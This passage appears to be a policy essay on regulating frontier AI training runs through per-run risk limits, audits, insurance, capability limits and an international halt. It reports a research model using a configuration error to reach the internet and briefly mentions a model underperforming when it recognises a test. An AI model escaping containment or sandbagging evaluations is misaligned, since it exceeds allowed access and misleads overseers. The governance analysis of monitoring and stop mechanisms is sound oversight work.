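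*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure. The team responsible for the run explains how it will contain and monitor the model and train it to behave well. Another employee then writes a dissent, looking for gaps and giving an independent view of the risk, and the team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and each of them can veto the run.

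The guidelines also require a run to pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time. OpenAI must have a plan for pausing every affected run if a new problem, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the safety case. Auditors must have enough access to check the safety case. OpenAI was still putting these measures into practice when it published them.

Giving each reviewer a veto makes approval harder, but how much this helps depends on how independent the reviewers are. Suppose each of three reviewers would spot a dangerous run half the time. If they judge independently, all three miss it only 1 time in 8. If they rely on the same flawed document, they may all miss it almost half the time. Vetoes also block more safe runs. If each reviewer independently blocks 10% of safe runs, the three together block about 27%.

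OpenAI paused training of its most capable models that month after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Jakarta Post, 2026). On 23 October, the company said it had resumed training with tighter security and no internet access (*OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, BNN Bloomberg, 2026).

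During the pause, OpenAI had AI agents attack its training environments. The agents found flaws in nearly all the remaining services that could give a model limited internet access, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI恢复最强AI模型训练 切断互联网访问以防意外* (2026). OpenAI fixed the flaws and restricted its networks further. It said that offline training was the responsible choice given the state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security. It also said it would restore internet access once it believed its safeguards were sufficient.

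OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's current precautions in November. Monitoring automatically stops a job if a model reaches the internet, and research jobs stop producing output within 35 seconds of being told to, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

### Whether a probability played any part

OpenAI paused because a model might have crossed a capability threshold and because its barriers had failed, and it resumed after strengthening the barriers. Its published reasons for either decision don't include a probability of catastrophe. Staff may have used estimates privately, since OpenAI says it makes them for some risks.

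The company probably didn't need a numerical risk limit to decide to stop. When a model reaches the internet from an environment that is supposed to prevent it, the safety argument for that environment has failed, whatever the risk. Deciding when to resume is harder, because repairs reduce the risk but without a limit nobody can tell whether they have reduced it enough, and the company that wants to continue makes that judgement.

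McKee (2026) argues in *Who Can Say No?* that anyone who claims to control AI should be able to point to a named person, a date, a number and a stop mechanism that someone has used or tested. OpenAI's process does fairly well by this standard because it identifies senior reviewers by role and the company has paused its own training more than once. However, its published numbers, such as the 35 seconds, are for how fast it can act, and none are for the level of danger that would make it act.

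Written dissent also requires employees who feel free to disagree. After OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni from its safety staff, where Wang had co-led the safety cases programme, they wrote *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies. They said that the way OpenAI handled and communicated the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. The letter gives one side of a dispute, and they acknowledged that other versions of events were circulating, but it shows why a regulator should want some dissents from people the developer cannot dismiss.

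### Four possible decisions in the running example

The example run's risk is initially 16 in a million above its limit. Suppose the developer trains the model offline, which halves the risk of the model acting on its own, and improves security, which halves the risk of theft. The developer also obtains a second, independent safety argument with a 5% chance of being wrong.

Finally, the developer agrees to stop the run if a test halfway through shows warning signs. That test catches 70% of dangerous abilities, so stopping at a warning removes 70% of the risk from misuse. This rule would also stop 22% of runs, and more than a third of those stops would be false alarms. The table gives the averages in chances per million, assuming the test works equally well for biological attacks and cyberattacks.

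| Source of risk | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Biological attack | 4.9 | 1.5 |
| Theft of the weights | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Model acting on its own | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Cyberattack | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Error in the risk model | 10 | 0.5 |
| Total | 21 | 4.8 |

The run's estimated risk is now 0.2 in a million below the limit, a margin far too small for any evidence to confirm. A regulator should therefore not approve a run on a low estimate alone, but should also require capability tests and a safety case. It can reasonably stop a run if every credible estimate is above the limit, so risk estimates are most useful as grounds for refusal.

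| Decision | Estimated risk | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Every credible estimate is below 5 in a million, even if nobody stops the run later | Tests and forecasts leave a wide margin below the capability thresholds, and the safeguards work |
| Start with checkpoints | Every credible estimate is below 5 in a million if the developer stops at a warning | The safety case covers each stage, and the developer has scheduled the tests and tried its stop |
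| Hold | Credible estimates fall on both sides of the limit | A safeguard is unfinished, or a new flaw undermines the safety case |
| Refuse | Every credible estimate is above the limit, even with all practicable safeguards | The run would probably produce abilities that no available safeguard can contain |

The regulator should apply the same table at each checkpoint. An unanswered alert would move a run to "hold" until somebody investigated the alert. When the regulator holds a run, it should state what evidence would lift the hold, because otherwise the hold becomes a refusal without reasons.

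If the table is applied strictly, the example run stays on hold even after all the improvements, because the second panel's figures would put the risk from the biological pathway 50 times higher. On the indirect route, a regulator that had already settled on 0.02 and 0.01 would let the run start with checkpoints, but the developer would need the 99-in-100 safeguards in place before continuing past a warning. The evidence is the same in both cases, but on the indirect route the regulator has already taken one side in the experts' disagreement.

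## Enforcing the limit

In the running example, the regulator has put the run on hold, and every week of waiting costs the developer money. The hold will last only if the regulator knows that the run exists, can see the evidence behind the risk estimate, and has staff who can judge it. The regulator also needs legal power to stop the computation and a penalty large enough to make ignoring the order unprofitable.

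### What existing rules provide

The European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act neither limit the probability of a catastrophe nor require a licence for an individual training run. The same is true of the published commitments in the accord that six AI companies signed with the White House in September 2026. The table compares all four with what enforcement needs. It describes the AI Act as adopted in 2024 and the state laws as their governors accepted them in 2025.

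| | EU AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the run | Developer must notify officials once it knows a model will pass the compute threshold | Public report when a model is deployed | Published safety protocols | No duty to report runs |
| Access to evidence | Officials can demand documents and test the model | Summaries of some risk assessments | Incident reports within 72 hours | Through an auditor the company hires |
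| A competent judge | AI Office, with outside experts | Nobody approves the estimate | New state office, which doesn't approve runs | Auditor and board committee |
| Power to stop the run | Only over models on the market | None | None | None |
| Largest penalty | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | None |

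The AI Act comes closest to enforcing such a limit, because officials can learn of a large run before it ends. But their power to have a model restricted or withdrawn applies to the European market, and a run can do harm before its model reaches that market.

The two state laws mainly require disclosure. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 partly because developers might otherwise cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. Preventing such cuts is a benefit, but a developer can publish a risk assessment without meeting any limit. The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have gone further by barring the release of a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. The governor signed it after agreeing on changes that brought it closer to California's law. Even the stricter version would have left a court to decide what probability was unreasonable.

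State penalties are also too small to enforce a hold on a frontier run. Suppose that waiting would cost the developer $300 million, and that it has a 50% chance of getting caught if it ignores the hold. The penalty must then exceed $600 million to deter it. A fine of 3% of revenue is that large only if the developer earns more than $20 billion a year, and California's $1 million penalty is 600 times too small.

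The accord had no dates until December, when the companies agreed on a timetable with the administration's AI task force. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and an independent committee of each company's board should aim to review compliance by the same day. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary. They also set no deadline for the auditors to finish, so a company could hire its auditor on time and complete several training runs before the auditor reports.

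The controls also cover fewer risks than a limit on catastrophe would. The White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, says they are meant "to ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That covers a model acting on its own, but not a person who misuses it or steals its weights. In September the White House was considering making the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. A binding version could give officials most of what the table lacks, though they would still have to choose a limit.

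### The draft federal bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published the confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

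These figures are a severity floor, which sets how bad a disaster must be before the power applies, whereas a probability limit sets how likely a disaster may be. Three invented models illustrate the difference. The first has a 30% chance of causing an accident that kills 40 people. That is an average of 12 deaths, but a 40-death accident is below the floor. The second is practically harmless, with a 1 in a billion chance of killing 60 people, but 60 deaths is above the floor. The third has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a million people at some point in the next five years. That risk is 200 times the running example's limit for one run, yet the government might be unable to block the model, because a disaster that may be years away is hard to call imminent.

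The draft refers to probability but gives no number. Its definition of catastrophic risk, quoted in Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026), requires a "foreseeable and material risk" of that much harm from a single incident. One judge might consider a 1 in 10,000 chance of mass death material, while another might require 1 in 10.

A severity floor reserves an emergency power for serious harms. It also lets lawyers argue over whether an attack would kill more than 50 people, using evidence that a judge can follow, whereas a probability limit could require the judge to decide whether a run's risk was 4 or 6 in a million. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the draft on other grounds in a statement reproduced in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.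 He wrote that the figures came from California law and did not relieve companies of liability for smaller harms. He also argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse, though he accepted that the thresholds might need another look.

Critics objected at least as much to the procedure. An independent evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it to the Department of Commerce, which would then have to petition a federal court. The draft bars any other agency or official from suspending a model, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. It would also have to consider how a blocking order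 would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm from not blocking the model.

Cimino compared the procedure to urgent action on workplace or chemical hazards. Mowshowitz replied that those are ordinary dangers, while a mistake with a frontier model may be impossible to undo. He added that American workplace law already lets officials obtain a temporary order without first notifying the employer. He wants the government to be able to block a model at once and defend the decision in court afterwards. He thinks it has already done this to Anthropic's Fable 5, but without a proper procedure and with lasting damage to relations with allies. That episode supports both sides, since it shows that officials may need to act quickly and can misuse an informal power.

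The burden of proof matters more than the figure of 50. A per-run limit requires the developer to show that the risk is low enough before the run starts, whereas the draft requires the government to show that the danger is imminent, probably after the run has finished. When credible estimates of a run's risk fall on both sides of the limit, as in the running example, the limit keeps the run on hold, but the draft lets the model go ahead.

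In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had called for a broader government power to stop or discourage a company from deploying a model when the risk of catastrophe is "significant", even if the harm is not imminent. The proposal also included penalties tied to global revenue that rise with repeated violations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Such penalties could be large enough to matter to a frontier developer. But "significant", like "material", does not specify a probability.

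The draft may improve. After the leak, Anthropic said it would revise the wording that overrides state laws. Hashim says that wording would have displaced SB 53 and the RAISE Act and stopped state courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds. He considers the draft much weaker overall than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that two House members introduced in July, but says the draft has better provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research.

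### Why a developer would report a low figure

A developer holds most of the evidence about its own run and gains from a low estimate. Suppose it reports a risk of 4 in a million when the true figure is 400 in a million, or 1 in 2,500. The run breaks the limit 80 times over, yet it almost certainly ends without a disaster, and nothing in the outcome contradicts the report. If the law punished only disasters, and starting the run early was worth $300 million, the fine would have to exceed

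$300 million × 2,500 = $750 billion

to deter the developer. Few companies could pay that, and a company that had just caused a million deaths would probably be bankrupt already.

Understating a risk doesn't require lying. A developer can leave out a pathway on which it has little data, or test its safeguards with attackers who have only a few days to prepare. It can also shop for estimates. Suppose an honest panel of experts is as likely to put the run's risk below the limit as above it. A developer that consults five such panels independently and submits only the lowest figure will pass with a probability of

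1 − 0.5^5 ≈ 97%.

Even if every panel estimates the risk honestly, a developer could commission several panels and report only the lowest estimate. The regulator can prevent this by requiring developers to register each panel before it starts work and submit every result.

Because outcomes provide so little evidence, the regulator mostly has to check the reasoning behind the risk estimates. It can check whether the analysts covered every pathway, used the average when the rules require it, and disclosed estimates that were unfavourable to the developer. It can also require the developer to forecast events that are common enough to test the forecasts against. If a developer predicts one case of unauthorised access a year and has five, bad luck is an unlikely explanation. If the true average were one a year and incidents were independent, five or more would occur in only about one year in 270.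 A developer that repeatedly underestimates how often small incidents happen has probably underestimated the risk of large ones too.

### Four ways to check the reasoning

The most direct remedy is a second estimate. Suppose the developer estimates the risk at 2 in a million and a panel appointed by the regulator estimates it at 40 in a million. The regulator averages them, gets 21 in a million and puts the run on hold. The developer would gain little by understating the risk, since reporting zero would lower the average only to 20. But both estimates may depend on tests the developer ran. METR thought less of Anthropic's monitoring after seeing examples the public report had left out, and a panel without that access could have been as optimistic as the company.

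Outside auditors can examine how a developer produced its evidence, but it matters who chooses them. Under the leaked draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and the developer could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, quoted by Hashim, expects auditors in such a market to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". If nine of ten auditors would reject a run, a developer that can choose will look for the tenth, whereas the run would have a 1 in 10 chance of getting through if the regulator assigned an auditor at random. A levy on developers could fund the auditors without letting any company decide who gets the work.

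The best argument for letting developers choose their own auditors is that very few people can do this job. A randomly assigned auditor may know less about frontier models than one the company trusts, and the company may share less with a stranger. A reviewer that a developer accepts can still be tough, as METR has shown by severely criticising Anthropic's reports while depending on Anthropic's cooperation. But the rule also has to work for a developer that would choose a lenient reviewer. Licensing auditors is a reasonable compromise because it sets a minimum standard and still leaves developers some choice. Two California bills move in this direction, and both had already passed the legislature when Lehane endorsed them for OpenAI in September. SB 813 would designate qualified independent organisations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would set registration and independence requirements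 for AI auditors.

Employees may know things that auditors miss. Suppose five analysts know that their company left a worrying estimate out of its submission, and each has an independent 20% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. If job protection raised each analyst's chance to 40%, the chance of at least one report would rise to about 92%. SB 53 already protects some employees who report catastrophic dangers. Such protection is inexpensive and works well against concealment, but it cannot help when the whole team sincerely believes an estimate that is too low.

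Penalties for misreporting would work better than penalties for disasters, because an investigator can prove that a company hid an expert panel without proving anything about the true risk. SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, though its maximum penalty is small. Larger penalties could backfire if they also punished honest mistakes. Anthropic disclosed that it had overlooked its contractor platforms and raised its own risk rating, and a fine for doing so would discourage other companies from looking for their own mistakes. Heavy penalties should therefore apply to concealment, and a company that promptly reports its own error should face a small penalty or none.

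These remedies address different failures, so a regulator would want all four. If it could adopt only one, the second estimate, made with full access to the evidence, would help most because it addresses honest optimism as well as dishonesty.

### Liability, insurance and loss exercises

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, would rely on insurers instead. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), he argues that letting developers pick their own safety auditors creates a conflict of interest, and that under compulsory liability insurance, insurers would risk their own capital on the risk assessments.

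Insurance gives someone other than the developer a financial reason to estimate the risk accurately. Unlike an auditor, who may keep a client by being too lenient, an insurer that is too lenient has to pay the claims. Insurance can also give developers a reason to take precautions beyond what a limit requires. Under a limit of 5 in a million per run, a developer whose run has a risk of 4 in a million gains nothing by reducing it to 2, but with insurance it would pay a lower premium.

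Insurance works well for accidents whose claims an insurer can afford to pay. If a model has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a $1 billion computer failure, the expected claim is $10 million, and the insurer has good reason to inspect the safeguards. Many of those safeguards also make a catastrophe less likely.

For the catastrophe itself the incentive nearly disappears. Valuing each life at $10 million, a disaster that kills a million people costs $10 trillion. Suppose the insurer has $10 billion and can lose no more than that. For a run with a risk of 5 in a million, its average loss is

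$10 billion × 5/1,000,000 = $50,000,

while the average harm to the public is $50 million. Even if the true risk were a hundred times higher, the insurer's average loss would be only $5 million, a small item in the budget of a frontier run. It has little reason to find out which figure is right.

Weil has elsewhere suggested that courts add punitive damages in smaller cases to reflect the disaster that might have happened. If a certain kind of incident is 10,000 times as common as the $10 trillion disaster it could lead to, each incident would carry an extra $1 billion in damages. Developers and insurers would then pay for catastrophic risk while they were still solvent. This would be difficult to apply because a court would have to estimate the ratio from the same thin evidence that a per-run limit relies on.

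Government can also ask insurers for information without making anyone buy a policy. For years the American government has required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. The government might describe a cyberattack that shuts down hospitals in ten cities for a week and ask each insurer how much it would lose. Because they would all work from the same scenario, large differences between their answers would reveal which assumptions matter.

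An exercise like this helps a government prepare for a disaster by showing where losses would fall and who would be unable to pay. A per-run limit is meant to prevent the disaster and gives nobody a reason to prepare for it. The exercise could also improve the last step of a risk model, where analysts estimate how much harm an attack would do. But it assumes that the attack happens, so it provides little evidence about whether one run is likely to cause it, and it can't stop anyone from going ahead with a run.

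### Shared capability limits

OpenAI wants governments to set common limits on capability. In September, Lehane called for "shared safety bars for when and how development should slow or stop", along with common ways to measure progress towards AI that improves itself. In November, OpenAI went further and proposed limiting how capable AI becomes relative to people.

The strongest argument for a capability limit is that all developers would stop at the same place, for a reason they can test. The limit applies to the resulting model, however many runs produced it, whereas a per-run limit would let a model gradually gain a dangerous ability over twenty runs, each with an acceptable risk estimate. Developers would also have much less to gain from an optimistic risk analyst, since nobody calculates a probability for each run.

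Developers could still gain by testing badly. A company that gives its model few tools and little time during an evaluation will find fewer dangerous abilities, and the model might underperform if it recognises the test. A capability limit would also not cover a less able model with very poor security, unless the rules include safeguards below the limit. Governments would still have to decide how much risk is tolerable to set the limit.

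Lehane would apply these rules only to the handful of well-resourced companies building the most capable systems, and would begin with voluntary industry standards if governments don't act. Voluntary standards could start sooner than any law, but the risk is that the companies would be setting their own limits. A limit that every leading developer can already meet wouldn't require any of them to change or stop what they are doing.

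### An international halt

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes a much larger step. The United States and China would lead a coalition that restricts the scale of AI training and bans research that leads towards AI far more capable than people. Inspectors would track AI chips and check what people use them for, because the parties would not trust one another. Existing AI applications could continue.

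A halt caps the total risk from all participating countries, which no national per-run limit can do. It is also easier to enforce, because an inspector who finds 50,000 undeclared chips running at full power has found a breach, but would have to decide whether to believe a risk estimate of 4 in a million. Cheating would leave traces in electricity use and chip purchases even if it caused no disaster.

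Felix Choussat argues in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) that a deal with China could be verified without new technology, which some sceptics dispute. He would have both countries give auditors comprehensive access to their major AI companies. This seems feasible for large companies with known data centres. It would be less effective against a secret government project, and companies would fear that inspectors from a rival country might steal their methods.

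A halt would forgo every benefit that stronger models would have brought, including any lives they would have saved. It also becomes harder to maintain as better methods reduce the computation needed to train a dangerous model, which is why Scher and colleagues propose restricting research as well as training. They acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. A halt makes most sense to someone who thinks the average frontier run's risk is far above any tolerable limit, because a per-run limit applied honestly would then stop nearly all the same runs.

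### When one country acts alone

A country that adopts a per-run limit by itself can still reduce the total risk. Suppose 100 of the decade's 200 runs take place there and 100 abroad, and that without a limit each carries a risk of 50 points, where a point is one chance in a million. The total is 10,000 points. If the domestic runs all stay and fall to 5 points each, the total drops to 5,500. If 25 of them move abroad and remain at 50 points, the total drops to 6,625. In both cases the limit cuts the total by at least a third, but leaves it several times higher than the 1,000 points the country meant to allow.

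The limit does harm if it drives developers to places where safeguards are worse than they would have been at home without it. If all 100 domestic runs moved and each then carried 150 points, the total would double to 20,000. All of them moving is unlikely, because a frontier run needs a huge data centre and a reliable supply of chips. A more realistic danger is that foreign rivals catch up while domestic runs wait, which is the argument developers make against pausing alone.

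The alternatives depend on other countries to different degrees. Carpenter's exercise works in a single country because it restricts nobody. Compulsory insurance can cover foreign companies that sell to domestic customers, though a court may struggle to collect from a company with no assets in the country. A capability limit in one country applies only to that country's developers, and a national halt stops all domestic frontier runs but no foreign ones.

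A government with a large market can influence developers outside its borders. The AI Act covers models sold in Europe wherever their developers trained them, and a per-run limit could work the same way. A foreign developer that wanted European or American customers would have to show that its run had met the limit, and could lose access to those markets if it had not. That would influence companies that need the sales, but it would not reach a model that a foreign government trained for its own use, or one whose developer published the weights online for anybody to download.
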